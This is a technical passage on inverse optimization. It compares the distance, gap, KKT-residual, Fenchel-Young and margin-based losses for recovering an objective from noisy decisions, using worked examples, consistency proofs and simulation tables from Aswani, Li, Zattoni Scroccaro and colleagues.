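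Varied signals help the two-plant analyst in the same way. In the earlier eight-day levy record, where plant 1 has a true cost advantage of $d=2$ and the mistake occurs at a levy of 1, each wrongly predicted day adds 32 to the total distance loss. The total is smallest when only one day is wrongly predicted, which happens for any $d$ from 1.5 to 2.5 and also for any $d$ from 0.5 to 1. Adding a ninth day, with a levy of 1.25 and no mistake, rules out the lower range and leaves 1.5 to 2.5, which contains the true value. The total gap over the same nine days is smallest for $d$ between 1.25 and 1.5, a range that excludes the true value.

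## Which losses find the right objective when data are noisy

When the data are exact, almost any of these losses works. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) consider decisions generated without error by a true objective with $d$ unknown parameters. They prove that, with high probability, an objective fitted to $T$ such decisions has a prediction error of at most order $d/T$, and that no better rate is possible for the estimators they consider. When the data are noisy, usually no informative candidate objective fits every decision. Minimizing different losses can then give different objectives, and some losses give a wrong one no matter how much data the analyst collects.

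### Two kinds of consistency

Aswani and colleagues distinguish two results an analyst might hope for as the number of observations $N$ grows, and define both using $Q(\theta)$, the distance loss averaged over signals and noise.

An estimate $\hat\theta_N$ is *risk consistent* if $Q(\hat\theta_N)$ approaches the lowest value of $Q$ that any candidate achieves. With enough data, such an estimate predicts decisions as well as the model allows, even if the model is wrong. An estimate is *estimation consistent* if $\hat\theta_N$ approaches the true $\theta^*$, which only makes sense if the model is right and $\theta^*$ can be identified from the decisions. Here "approaches" means convergence in probability, so the chance of missing by more than any fixed tolerance goes to zero as the amount of data grows. Neither property determines how much data is needed.

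Estimates that converge to the right parameters normally lead to the right predictions, but they may not if the predictions jump at those parameters. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (Aswani, 2017) gives the example of a set that contains only 1 when $\theta>0$, only $-1$ when $\theta<0$, and everything from $-1$ to 1 when $\theta=0$. If the true $\theta$ is 0, the estimates $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13,\dots$ converge to it, but each predicts only 1 instead of the whole interval from $-1$ to 1.

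### When decisions identify the objective

Estimation consistency requires an *identifiability condition*, which Aswani and colleagues split into three parts:

1. Each observed decision is an optimal decision under $\theta^*$ plus noise. The noise averages zero, has finite variance and is independent of both the signal and the optimal decision.
2. Every other candidate predicts a different decision for some set of signals that has a positive probability of occurring.
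3. For any given candidate, the probability of a signal at which several decisions tie is zero.

The third part excludes the zero vector and other degenerate solutions, which make decisions tie at every signal. It holds for strictly convex costs, and for linear programs whose costs vary continuously with the signal.

The two power plants fail the second part if demand and capacities never change, because every pair of costs with $\theta_1<\theta_2$ predicts $(6,4)$. It then makes more sense to estimate the decision than the costs. Ahmadi and colleagues fit a single optimal decision to all the noisy records of a repeated choice and report every objective compatible with it. With the squared loss and $N$ records, the expected distance between their estimate and the true decision is at most $2\sigma/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared length of the noise. If $\sigma=1$, the bound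 is 0.1 with 400 records. For linear costs, they then round the estimate to a corner, which is the correct one with probability tending to one as $N$ grows. From the correct corner, the analyst can conclude only that $\theta_1\le\theta_2$, which is all that can be learned about the costs from these data.

### What Aswani and colleagues prove

Their theorems assume continuous costs and constraints that are convex in the decision, a bounded feasible region with an interior, and a closed and bounded set of candidates. Under these assumptions and the identifiability condition, minimizing the distance loss is estimation consistent, even for linear costs. The expected loss is the expected squared decision error plus the noise variance, so $\theta^*$ minimizes it. The second part of the identifiability condition rules out any other minimizer.

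If the cost is strictly convex in the decision, minimizing the distance loss is also risk consistent, whether or not the model is right. The guarantee is weaker for linear costs and a wrong model. The best-fitting candidate might make two decisions tie for optimal, which lowers its loss because either decision counts as a correct prediction. Estimates can come arbitrarily close to such a candidate without ever producing the tie, so their loss stays higher. Aswani and colleagues therefore prove risk consistency only for the relaxed loss, which counts every decision within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of optimal as a prediction.

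They also prove by counterexample that the KKT-residual method of Keshavarz and colleagues and the first-order method of Bertsimas and colleagues are neither estimation consistent nor risk consistent. This rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that the methods fail on every problem. In the counterexample, the forward problem is to minimize $x^2-(\theta+u)x$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, where the true $\theta^*$ is 10 and the signal $u$ is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The best decisions are therefore 5 and 10. Noise of $-1$ or 1, also with equal probability, is added to each decision, so the analyst sees 4, 6, 9 and 11 equally often. As the data grow, the first-order estimate converges to 9.84 and the KKT estimate to 6.59, instead of the true value of 10.

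Aswani and colleagues attribute the failure of both methods to the fact that they measure how suboptimal a noisy decision looks, in terms of cost and constraint violation, although the noise acts on the decision itself. This is correct for the two methods they test, but other losses based on suboptimality need not fail.

### Two wrong limits

One of their simulations is simple enough to work out by hand. The forward problem is to minimize $(\theta+u)x$ over $x\in[-1,1]$. The signal $u$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, the true $\theta^*$ is 1, and the noise $w$ is standard normal. Since $1+u$ is never negative, the best decision is always $-1$, and the analyst observes $\hat x=-1+w$.

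Write $c=\theta+u$ for the unit cost under a candidate $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1. The candidate correctly predicts $-1$ when $c>0$ and wrongly predicts 1 when $c<0$. The gap, which equals the first-order loss here, is

$$c\,(\hat x+1)=c\,w\ \text{ if } c>0,\qquad c\,(\hat x-1)=|c|\,(2-w)\ \text{ if } c<0.$$

The first-order method clips negative values to zero, and Aswani and colleagues square the result. Half of the noise is negative, so the average of the clipped $w^2$ is 0.5. The average of the clipped $(2-w)^2$ is 4.99. It remains to average $c^2$ over the signals. Since $c$ is uniform between $\theta-1$ and $\theta+1$, the positive values contribute $(1+\theta)^3/6$ and the negative ones $(1-\theta)^3/6$. With unlimited data, the method therefore minimizes

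$$0.5\,(1+\theta)^3+4.99\,(1-\theta)^3.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1+\theta)/(1-\theta)=\sqrt{4.99/0.5}\approx3.16$, and so $\theta\approx0.52$.

For the KKT residual, let $s$ be the distance from the observed decision to the endpoint that the candidate predicts, which is $|w|$ for a correct prediction and $|2-w|$ for a wrong one. The method chooses a price $\lambda$ for the constraint at that endpoint to minimize

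$$(|c|-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2s^2.$$

The best price is $|c|/(1+s^2)$, which leaves a squared residual of $c^2s^2/(1+s^2)$. The factor $s^2/(1+s^2)$ averages 0.344 when the prediction is right and 0.715 when it is wrong, so the method minimizes

$$0.344\,(1+\theta)^3+0.715\,(1-\theta)^3,$$

and its estimate approaches 0.18. The factor can never exceed 1, so the residual penalizes a wrong prediction only about twice as heavily as the noise around a right one.

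In the simulation with 1,000 observations, the average error was 0.478 for the first-order method and 0.817 for the KKT method, close to the calculated limits of 0.48 and 0.82. The distance loss had an average error of 0.0009. With an estimate of 0.52, the predicted endpoint is wrong for 24% of signals, and with an estimate of 0.18, it is wrong for 41%.

In both methods, noise adds to the loss even when the prediction is right, and it adds more when $|c|$ is large. Here, lowering $\theta$ reduces this added loss by making the unit costs smaller. The distance loss doesn't have this problem because it does not multiply the noise by $c$.

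### The plain gap finds the right answer

Now leave the gap alone, without clipping or squaring it. When the prediction is right, the gap is $c\,w$, which averages zero. When it is wrong, the gap averages $2|c|$. The expected gap is then

$$\tfrac12\int_0^{1-\theta}2c\,dc=\frac{(1-\theta)^2}{2},$$

which is smallest at $\theta=1$, the true value. If the true value is some other $\theta^*$ between $-1$ and 1, the same calculation gives $(\theta-\theta^*)^2/2$.

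So the bias comes from what the methods do to the gap. The table lists the large-sample estimate for each variant. The two middle columns give the average effect of noise, before multiplying by the weight, when the candidate's prediction is right and when it is wrong.

| Loss | Right prediction | Wrong prediction | Weight | Estimate (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gap | 0 | 2 | $\lvert c\rvert$ | 1 |
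| Clipped gap | 0.40 | 2.01 | $\lvert c\rvert$ | 0.67 |
| Absolute gap | 0.80 | 2.02 | $\lvert c\rvert$ | 0.43 |
| Squared gap | 1 | 5 | $c^2$ | 0.38 |
| Squared clipped gap | 0.50 | 4.99 | $c^2$ | 0.52 |
| Squared KKT residual | 0.34 | 0.72 | $c^2$ | 0.18 |
| Squared distance | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Clipping and squaring each cause bias on their own. An impossible observation such as $-1.5$ has a negative gap under a correct candidate, which is needed to offset the positive gap of an observation such as $-0.5$. Clipping discards the negative gap, and taking the absolute value turns it into a further penalty.

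The same thing happens in the counterexample of Aswani and colleagues. At the signal 20, the observations 9 and 11 have gaps of $\theta+1$ and $1-\theta$. The sum of these gaps does not depend on $\theta$, so the other two observations determine the estimate, and the plain gap gives exactly 10. Clipping removes the negative gap of the observation 11 and moves the estimate to 9. Using the absolute gap instead moves it to 8.

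For costs that are linear in the decision, the argument is general. Let $c_\theta(u)$ be the vector of unit costs under $\theta$, and let $\hat x=x^*+w$. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[c_\theta(u)\cdot(\hat x-x^\theta)\big]=\mathbb E\big[c_\theta(u)\cdot(x^*-x^\theta)\big]+\mathbb E\big[c_\theta(u)\cdot w\big].$$

The last term is zero because the noise has mean zero at every signal. This leaves the expected gap of the noise-free decisions, which is never negative and is zero at $\theta^*$. Under the identifiability condition, it is positive at every other $\theta$. The plain gap is also continuous in $\theta$, so its minimizer over a bounded set of candidates converges to $\theta^*$.

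Chan and colleagues write in their review that inverse problems based on the gap "do not possess statistical properties", apart from a bound on how far the expected loss can exceed the average loss in the data. But they define the gap with an absolute value, which leads to 0.43 in this example. Li and colleagues use the gap without the absolute value and write that nobody knows whether minimizing it controls the decision error. For linear costs and noise that averages zero, minimizing it does control the decision error in the limit, because the estimate converges to $\theta^*$ and ties at $\theta^*$ have probability zero.

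In the example, the plain gap is less precise than the distance loss because it is nearly flat around its minimum, whereas the distance loss rises in a straight line on both sides. A candidate at distance $\Delta$ from $\theta^*$ has an excess gap of $\Delta^2/2$ and an expected squared decision error of $2\Delta$, so an excess gap of 0.005 still allows a decision error of 0.2. The plain gap's estimate is roughly minus the average observed decision, capped at 1. With 1,000 observations, its average error would be about 0.013, more than ten times the 0.0009 that Aswani and colleagues measured for the distance loss. However, the plain gap gives the analyst a convex problem to solve instead of a grid search.

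The plain gap also needs the other parts of the identifiability condition. Suppose the operator of the two plants runs $(6,4)$ every day under a fixed signal, and the meter adds independent errors with the same symmetric distribution to both readings. If the costs must sum to 1, the expected gap is zero for every $\theta_1\le\theta_2$, so the best fit among them depends only on the errors. It is $(0,1)$ when the average error is higher at plant 1 than at plant 2, and the tie $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ when it is lower. Each happens about half the time, however many days the log covers.

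### Denoising the decisions first

Aswani and colleagues offer a faster alternative to their grid search, which they call *semiparametric* because it combines a model-free step with a fitted objective. First, it replaces each observed decision with a weighted average of the decisions made under similar signals:

$$\bar x_i=\frac{\sum_j K\big((u_j-u_i)/h\big)\,\hat x_j}{\delta+\sum_j K\big((u_j-u_i)/h\big)}.$$

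The kernel $K$ gives the most weight to nearby signals and none to those further away than the bandwidth $h$. The small constant $\delta$ keeps the denominator away from zero. For example, if a homeowner sets the thermostat on many days when it is about 30 degrees outside, the average of those settings is close to the one they were aiming for.

Then the method chooses the $\theta$ with the smallest average gap for these denoised decisions. Most of the noise has averaged out before it enters the cost, so it no longer distorts the comparison between candidate values of $\theta$. Aswani and colleagues prove that the method is estimation consistent if the analyst knows the constraints and the cost is smooth, strictly convex in the decision, and linear in $\theta$ (apart from a possible known term). The proof also requires that extreme noise is rare enough and that signals of every kind keep occurring.

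Their proof guarantees only very slow convergence. With $m$ components in the signal, it shows that the largest denoising error eventually falls below $N^{-1/(18m)}$. For a single component, halving this bound takes $2^{18}$, or about 260,000, times as many observations. The actual error can be far smaller than the bound, but averaging over similar signals becomes harder as the signal gains components, because fewer past days resemble any given one. Aswani and colleagues expect the grid search to need less data and the semiparametric method less computation.

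Strict convexity matters because the best decision then changes smoothly with the signal. With linear costs it jumps from corner to corner, and an average across a jump is a decision nobody would choose. Li and colleagues tested the method on a linear problem with a budget on the total of all components. Its parameter error was 2.46 with 50 observations and 2.59 with 1,000. The decision error of the first-order method, which uses the gap when costs are linear, fell from 3.90 to 1.60 as the data grew, but its parameter error rose from 3.81 to 4.56. The KKT method got worse on both measures.

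In another linear problem, $\theta$ multiplies the signal, so doubling $\theta$ changes no decision. All three methods returned estimates close to zero, but only the first-order estimates had the right signs and predicted every decision correctly.

In control theory, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) also removes noise before fitting an objective. It estimates the moments of the noise-free behaviour, such as its averages and squares, then looks for an objective that explains them. As the data grow, the error in these moments shrinks to at most a constant times the error of the method's polynomial approximation. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues instead keep the noisy decisions and make the gap loss robust to them, which reduced prediction errors in their simulations.

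### Mistakes that stay within the constraints

All of these guarantees assume that the noise averages to zero around the best decision. This assumption fails when the best decision is at a corner of the feasible set and the mistakes are feasible, because every such mistake raises the true objective value and so the mistakes cannot cancel out.

To see the effect, keep the problem of minimizing $(\theta+u)x$ between $-1$ and 1, but replace the measurement noise with mistakes. Suppose the decision maker picks the wrong endpoint with probability $\rho$, whatever the signal. Every decision is feasible, so clipping has no effect. Up to a constant, the expected gap is now

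$$\frac{\theta^2}{2}-(1-2\rho)\,\theta^*\theta,$$

which is smallest at $\theta=(1-2\rho)\,\theta^*$. If one decision in ten is a mistake, the estimate is 20% too close to zero, and more data does not correct it.

A mistake adds $2|\theta+u|$ to the cost under the candidate objective, so it adds less under candidates with smaller unit costs. This pulls the estimate toward objectives under which the two endpoints have nearly equal cost, and when the signal is fixed, nothing offsets that pull. The record of nine plans $(6,4)$ and one plan $(2,8)$ is the extreme case, where the estimated costs are exactly equal.

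The distance loss still finds $\theta^*$ here as long as $\rho$ is below one half, because each wrong prediction adds the same amount whatever the stakes. The theorem of Aswani and colleagues doesn't cover this result, which relies on there being only two endpoints. In general, squared distance favours the optimal decision closest to the average choice at each signal, which can be the wrong decision if mistakes mostly go in one direction.

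Recorded decisions can be both suboptimal and noisy, since a person may settle for a good-enough decision and a meter may then misread it. In his 2017 paper, Aswani estimates the objective and the amount of suboptimality together. He shows that earlier approaches are inconsistent under measurement noise and proves that his method is consistent under mild conditions.

### Unknown curvature

The argument for the plain gap also assumes that costs are linear in the decision. If the cost curves upward, noise raises the average cost of the observed decisions, because errors in the two directions no longer cancel. For the cost $\tfrac k2x^2-ux$, the noise adds $\tfrac k2$ times its variance to the expected gap. If the analyst knows $k$, this term is the same for all candidates and doesn't affect which one has the smallest expected gap, as in the counterexample, where minimizing the plain gap gave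 10. If $k$ is unknown, the term biases the estimate toward small $k$, and so toward flat objectives.

Suppose there are no constraints, the true $k$ is 1, and both the signal and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1. The best decision is then $u$, while a candidate $k$ predicts $u/k$. The expected gap is

$$\frac k2\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^2+\frac k2=k-1+\frac1{2k},$$

which is smallest at $k=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. The fitted model predicts decisions that are 41% too large. The squared KKT residual is the squared slope of the cost, with an expected value of $(k-1)^2+k^2$. Its minimum is at $k=0.5$, which doubles every prediction. The distance loss has an expected value of $(1-1/k)^2+1$ and gives the correct answer.

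An experiment by Aswani and colleagues seems to show the same bias in a more realistic problem. A consumer divides a budget among 11 goods, and the analyst estimates the weights of ten logarithmic utility terms, knowing the weight of the eleventh term. The true weights are all 1, and the analyst allows values from 0.5 to 2. With 1,000 observations, the KKT method had an error of 1.5811, which is the error when all ten estimates equal the lower limit of 0.5, since $0.5\sqrt{10}=1.5811$. The first-order method had a similar error of 1.597. Smaller weights make the objective flatter, so both methods flattened it about as much as the limits allowed.

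### Results on quadratic, misspecified and real data

The error of the inconsistent methods depends on how often the constraints bind. In a quadratic experiment, Aswani and colleagues minimized $x^2-(\theta+u)x$ between 0 and 1, with a true $\theta^*$ of 0.5, signals $u$ uniform between 0 and 2, and standard normal noise. The best decision lies inside the interval for three quarters of the signals. The table shows the average parameter error over 100 repetitions.

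| Observations | Distance loss | KKT residual | First-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.458 | 0.507 | 0.949 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.296 |

The KKT method comes close to the right answer here, unlike in the linear problem, where its error was 0.817. The curvature is known, and most of the decisions are at points where the residual is just the slope of the cost. An analyst with a similar problem might reasonably accept that small error to get a convex program.

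Two further experiments used a model that could not be exactly right. In one, the data came from minimizing $\tfrac32x^2-(1+u)x$, and Aswani and colleagues fitted a model with cost $x^2-(\theta+u)x$. In the other, the noise-free decision came from a formula, $\sqrt u$ capped at 1, instead of an optimization problem. The next table gives the prediction error after subtracting the noise variance, which no method can avoid.

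| Data | Observations | Distance loss | KKT residual | First-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong curvature | 10 | 0.0216 | 0.0168 | 0.0249 |
| Wrong curvature | 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0132 | 0.0042 |
| Square root | 10 | 0.0294 | 0.0394 | 0.0343 |
| Square root | 1,000 | not legible | 0.0518 | 0.0072 |

In the wrong-curvature problem, the KKT method predicted best with ten observations, which is possible because consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy in small samples. With 1,000 observations, the distance loss predicted much better than the KKT method. In the square-root problem, more data made the KKT method worse, while the first-order method kept improving.

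The semiparametric method shows the same pattern in larger problems. In a ten-dimensional version of the square-root problem with ten observations, its error was 0.418, compared with 0.365 for the KKT method and 0.347 for the first-order method. With 1,000 observations, its error was 0.066, compared with 0.521 for the KKT method and 0.260 for the first-order method. Aswani and colleagues also tried a problem with 100 unknown parameters, a logarithmic cost and a constraint that changed with the signal. The parameter error was 2.7 for the semiparametric method, 8.2 for the first-order method and 17.8 for the KKT method.

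Their only test on real decisions used a thermostat in a building on the Berkeley campus. The model assumes that occupants choose a setpoint $x$ between 70 and 76 degrees Fahrenheit to minimize

$$\theta_1(x-76)^2+(x-\theta_2-u)^2,$$

where $u$ is the outside temperature. The parameter $\theta_1$ is the weight on saving energy, and $\theta_2$ is how much warmer than the outside air the occupants would like the room to be. Aswani and colleagues fitted the model to up to 1,000 observations and tested it on 14,500 others. With the full 1,000, the mean squared prediction error was 1.31 for the distance loss, 2.22 for the KKT method and 2.21 for the first-order method. In degrees, that is a typical error of about 1.1 instead of 1.5. The distance loss was already at 1.37 with only ten observations.

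This is good evidence that the distance loss predicts better in this building, but weaker evidence about the occupants' preferences. The test measures squared distance, which the distance loss also minimizes, and nobody knows the true $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The noise is also unlikely to satisfy the identifiability condition. A thermostat records its setpoint accurately, so most of the misfit probably comes from the occupants or the model, and no setpoint can fall outside the limits. In addition, $\theta_1$ changes the curvature of the cost, which may have pushed the other two methods toward a flatter objective.

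## Losses with smoothing or a margin

When an operator's plans are feasible but suboptimal, minimizing the plain gap tends to produce costs that make the observed plans tie. Li and colleagues prevent this by adding a little curvature to the forward problem, so that only one plan can be best. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues instead require the observed plan to beat each alternative by a margin. Both losses remain convex in $\theta$ when costs are linear in $\theta$.

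### Smoothing the forward problem

Let $c_\theta(u)$ be the vector of unit costs under $\theta$. Add a term $\lambda\Omega(x)$ to the cost, where $\lambda>0$ is a weight that the analyst chooses and $\Omega$ is a strongly convex function such as $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$. The smoothed forward problem has exactly one solution, $x^\theta_\lambda$. The *Fenchel-Young loss* is the suboptimality gap of the observed decision in this new problem:

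$$L_\lambda(\theta;\hat x,u)=c_\theta(u)\cdot\hat x+\lambda\Omega(\hat x)-\min_{x}\big[c_\theta(u)\cdot x+\lambda\Omega(x)\big].$$

When $\lambda=0$, the loss is the plain gap. Blondel, Martins and Niculae developed the loss for structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that predicts whole objects such as sentences or rankings, and Li and colleagues brought it to inverse optimization. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) defines the loss for sets of decisions that may be discrete, continuous or mixed. In that definition, the minimum is taken over the convex hull of the set, which contains every weighted average of allowed decisions.

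If the unit costs are linear in $\theta$, the loss is convex for the same reason as the gap. When $\theta$ is itself the vector of unit costs, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_\lambda=\hat x-x^\theta_\lambda,$$

the observed decision minus the predicted one. This follows from Danskin's theorem, by which the slope of a minimum value is the slope of the objective at the minimizer, if the minimizer is unique.

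The plain gap has a subgradient of the same form, but its prediction jumps between corners. The smoothed prediction cannot jump. Take $\Omega(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ and let $x$ and $x'$ be the smoothed decisions for costs $c$ and $c'$. Neither problem improves by moving toward the other's solution, so

$$(c+\lambda x)\cdot(x'-x)\ge0,\qquad (c'+\lambda x')\cdot(x-x')\ge0.$$

Adding these gives $(c-c')\cdot(x'-x)\ge\lambda\|x'-x\|^2$, and therefore $\|x-x'\|\le\|c-c'\|/\lambda$. A small change in the costs moves the prediction by a small amount, so ordinary gradient descent works, including on random batches of observations.

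At $\theta=(0,0)$, the smoothed operator of the two plants minimizes $\Omega$ alone and runs $(5,5)$. Zero costs therefore fit only that plan perfectly, whereas without smoothing they fit every feasible plan.

As with the plain gap, zero-mean measurement noise doesn't harm the fit, because the loss is linear in $\hat x$ except for the term $\lambda\Omega(\hat x)$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$.

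### Nine plans against one, smoothed

For the ten-day record of nine plans $(6,4)$ and one plan $(2,8)$, the average gradient is zero when the smoothed prediction equals the average plan, $(5.6,\,4.4)$. Let $d=\theta_2-\theta_1$ be the cost advantage of plant 1. With $\Omega(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, the smoothed prediction for plant 1 is $5+d/(2\lambda)$, provided this lies between the plant's limits of 2 and 6. Setting it equal to 5.6 gives $d=1.2\lambda$. If $\lambda=0.1$ and the costs sum to 1, the estimate is $(0.44,\,0.56)$.

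The fit now ranks the plants correctly. It is the same fit as in the earlier repair that added a known quadratic term to the operator's costs, but Li and colleagues drop the term after fitting and solve the original forward problem. They therefore predict $(6,4)$ for tomorrow rather than a plan the operator never ran.

However, the ranking depends on $\Omega$. The squared length is smallest at equal outputs, $(5,5)$, which is closer to $(6,4)$ than to $(2,8)$. If the operator had run $(6,4)$ on only seven days in ten, the average output of plant 1 would be 4.8, below 5, and the fit would make plant 2 cheaper. Plant 1 comes out cheaper only if the operator runs $(6,4)$ on more than three quarters of the days. Measuring the squared length from the midpoint $(4,6)$ instead removes this bias and gives $d=3.2\lambda$ for the original record. For any centre, the size of $d$ is proportional to $\lambda$,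 which the analyst chooses.

### Bounding the decision error

Li and colleagues show that a small Fenchel-Young loss limits the decision error, at the price of a term for the smoothing itself. The smoothed cost has curvature of at least $\lambda$, so the earlier inequality between gap and distance gives $L_\lambda(\theta;x^*,u)\ge\tfrac\lambda2\|x^*-x^\theta_\lambda\|^2$. The distance from $x^\theta$ to $x^*$ is at most the distance from $x^\theta$ to $x^\theta_\lambda$ plus the distance from there to $x^*$. Since $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$,

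$$\mathbb E\|x^\theta-x^*\|^2\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb E\|x^\theta_\lambda-x^\theta\|^2+\frac4\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[L_\lambda(\theta;x^*,u)\big].$$

Lowering $\lambda$ shrinks the first term on the right but increases the second. For a linear cost over a ball, the first term is exactly zero until $\lambda$ passes a threshold. It is also zero at a corner whose advantage is large enough. For example, the smoothed operator runs $(6,4)$ whenever $d\ge2\lambda$.

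In Li and colleagues' statement of the theorem, the last term contains the *excess* loss, which is the expected loss of $\theta$ minus the lowest expected loss of any candidate. That version needs one candidate whose smoothed decisions are right at every signal. They assume such a candidate for each signal separately, which they concede could be a strong assumption, but this doesn't guarantee that one candidate works for all signals. Suppose a decision $x$ between $-1$ and 1 is chosen to minimize $(\theta+u)x$, the true $\theta^*$ is 0.01, and $u$ is 0 on 90% of days and $-0.02$ on the others. The best decision is $-1$ on the common days and 1 on the rare ones. With $\lambda=0.1$ and exact data, the expected loss is smallest at $\theta=0.082$, which predicts $-1$ every day. The excess loss is zero and the smoothing term is 0.09, yet the expected squared decision error is 0.4. Any $\lambda$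 up to 0.01 removes the mistake. In general, $\lambda$ has to be small compared with the differences in objective value between decisions.

### Smoothing in simulations

The earlier budget problem has ten components that must be nonnegative and add up to at most 3. Standard normal noise distorts the recorded decisions. Li and colleagues set $\lambda=0.1$ and averaged over 100 repetitions. The table gives their results with 1,000 observations. Parameter error is the sum of the absolute errors in the ten costs, and time is the total for all 100 repetitions.

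| Method | Parameter error | Decision error | Regret | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenchel-Young | 0.38 | 1.33 | 0.01 | 97 |
| First-order | 4.56 | 1.60 | 0.03 | 79 |
| Semiparametric | 2.59 | 2.64 | 0.11 | 3,574 |
| KKT residual | 4.96 | 8.40 | 0.96 | 50 |

The Fenchel-Young loss has a large advantage for the parameters and a modest one for the decisions. It is no faster than the first-order method here, because each gradient step requires running a solver. When each component of the decision instead varies freely between $-1$ and 1, a formula gives the smoothed decision, and the Fenchel-Young runs took 3 seconds, against 54 for the first-order method and 3,206 for the semiparametric one.

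Beating the first-order method in these tests shows little about whether smoothing improves on the plain gap, because that method minimizes squared slacks, which biases the estimate under noise even without ties. Varying $\lambda$ gives a better comparison, since $\lambda=0$ is the plain gap. In the problem with free components and unit costs $\theta+u$, the errors hardly changed between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=0.5$ and rose beyond that, which agrees with the earlier argument that the plain gap is already consistent for linear costs. In the budget problem, the errors dropped sharply as soon as $\lambda$ was positive. When $\theta$ multiplied the signal, so that setting all costs to zero trivially minimized the plain gap, $\lambda=0$ gave decisions far from optimal, and even a tiny positive $\lambda$ made them nearly perfect.

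Smoothing can increase the decision error when the data are exact. In the budget problem with 1,000 noise-free observations, the decision error was 0.53 for the Fenchel-Young loss and zero for both the first-order and KKT methods.

### A margin from the middle of the inverse-feasible set

The other repair starts with data that some cost vector explains exactly. Suppose the log contains only $(6,4)$. The nonnegative costs that explain it form a wedge of directions from $(1,1)$, where the plants cost the same, to $(0,1)$, where plant 1 is free. A solver that accepts any exact fit may return $(1,1)$. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose the *incenter*, the direction farthest in angle from the boundary of the inverse-feasible set. The wedge is 45 degrees wide, so the incenter lies 22.5 degrees from each side, at $(0.29,\,0.71)$ when the costs sum to 1.

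In general, each alternative $x$ to an observed decision $\hat x_i$ contributes one flat piece of boundary, on which the two decisions tie. If $\theta$ has length 1, its distance from that boundary is the cost advantage of $\hat x_i$ divided by the length of the feature difference. Maximizing the smallest such distance $r$ means solving

$$\max_{\|\theta\|=1,\;r}\ r\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot\big(\phi(x,u_i)-\phi(\hat x_i,u_i)\big)\ \ge\ r\,\big\|\phi(x,u_i)-\phi(\hat x_i,u_i)\big\|$$

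for every observation $i$ and every $x\in X(u_i)$. The requirement $\|\theta\|=1$ makes this nonconvex. But if the inverse-feasible set has an interior, the best $r$ is positive, and dividing $\theta$ by $r$ turns the problem into

$$\min_\theta\ \|\theta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot\big(\phi(x,u_i)-\phi(\hat x_i,u_i)\big)\ \ge\ \big\|\phi(x,u_i)-\phi(\hat x_i,u_i)\big\|.$$

This is a convex program. The observed decision's objective value must now be better than each alternative's by at least the distance between the two decisions, and a shorter $\theta$ that meets this requirement corresponds to a wider angle.

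The data determine the boundary, so the incenter is the objective that still fits the data after the largest disturbance. Besbes and colleagues had proposed the *circumcenter*, which minimizes the largest angle to any objective that fits. It protects against the worst possible true objective rather than against disturbed data. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even evaluating one candidate by this criterion is NP-hard. In their simulations with exact data, the incenter gave smaller errors in parameters, decisions and cost than the circumcenter. The incenter took 98 seconds, the circumcenter 1,323, and an arbitrary perfect fit 69.

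Side conditions affect the result. In these simulations, costs must be nonnegative, but this constraint has no margin. Applied to $(6,4)$, that version would push the estimate to $(0,1)$.

### The augmented suboptimality loss

Conflicting decisions leave no $\theta$ that satisfies every margin. The remedy is to let each observation fall short and penalize the shortfall, as the soft-margin support vector machine does in classification. Writing $\Delta(\hat x,x)$ for any measure of distance between decisions, the largest shortfall for one observation is the *augmented suboptimality loss*

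$$\ell^{\text{aug}}_\theta(\hat x,u)=\max_{x\in X(u)}\Big[\theta\cdot\big(\phi(\hat x,u)-\phi(x,u)\big)+\Delta(\hat x,x)\Big].$$

The analyst minimizes the average of this loss plus a penalty $\kappa R(\theta)$, such as a multiple of $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$. When $\Delta=0$, the loss is the plain gap. When the set of decisions is finite, it is the structured hinge loss, which treats each decision as a class and requires a larger margin over classes that are more wrong. Maximum margin planning, a method for learning route costs from demonstrations, is a special case.

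The loss is an upper bound on the prediction error $\Delta(\hat x,x^\theta)$. Putting $x=x^\theta$ into the maximum gives $\ell^{\text{aug}}_\theta\ge\Delta(\hat x,x^\theta)$ for any allowed $\hat x$, because the observed decision cannot have a lower cost than the optimal one under $\theta$. The plain gap gives no such bound when costs are linear. Zero costs are also no longer attractive, because their loss is the distance from $\hat x$ to the farthest alternative.

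The inner maximum is generally harder to compute than the forward problem because it maximizes a distance term, which is convex. For continuous decisions, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any component, which splits the maximum into two simpler problems per component. In a test on decisions with both continuous and whole-number components, this approach took 7,060 seconds and was only slightly more accurate than using a margin on the whole-number components alone, which took 694 seconds.

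The augmented problem is easier to solve for routes. If a route is represented as a list of zeros and ones, the number of streets on which it differs from the observed route is linear in its entries. The augmented problem is then an ordinary route problem with 1 added to the cost of each street on the observed route and 1 subtracted from the cost of every other street. A route planner that accepts negative costs can solve it.

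Real delivery records may violate the model's constraints because part of a tour is missing or the driver returned to a customer to drop off a forgotten parcel. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest setting negative losses to zero in these cases. This keeps the problem convex, but the same clipping biased the first-order method under measurement noise.

### Stochastic approximate mirror descent

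A record of thousands of tours makes a full optimization expensive, since each tour has an enormous number of alternatives. The algorithm that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose repeats three operations:

1. Draw one observation at random.
2. Find, at least approximately, the alternative $x$ with the largest $\Delta(\hat x,x)-\theta\cdot\phi(x,u)$.
3. Update $\theta$ using $g=\phi(\hat x,u)-\phi(x,u)$ plus the slope of the penalty.

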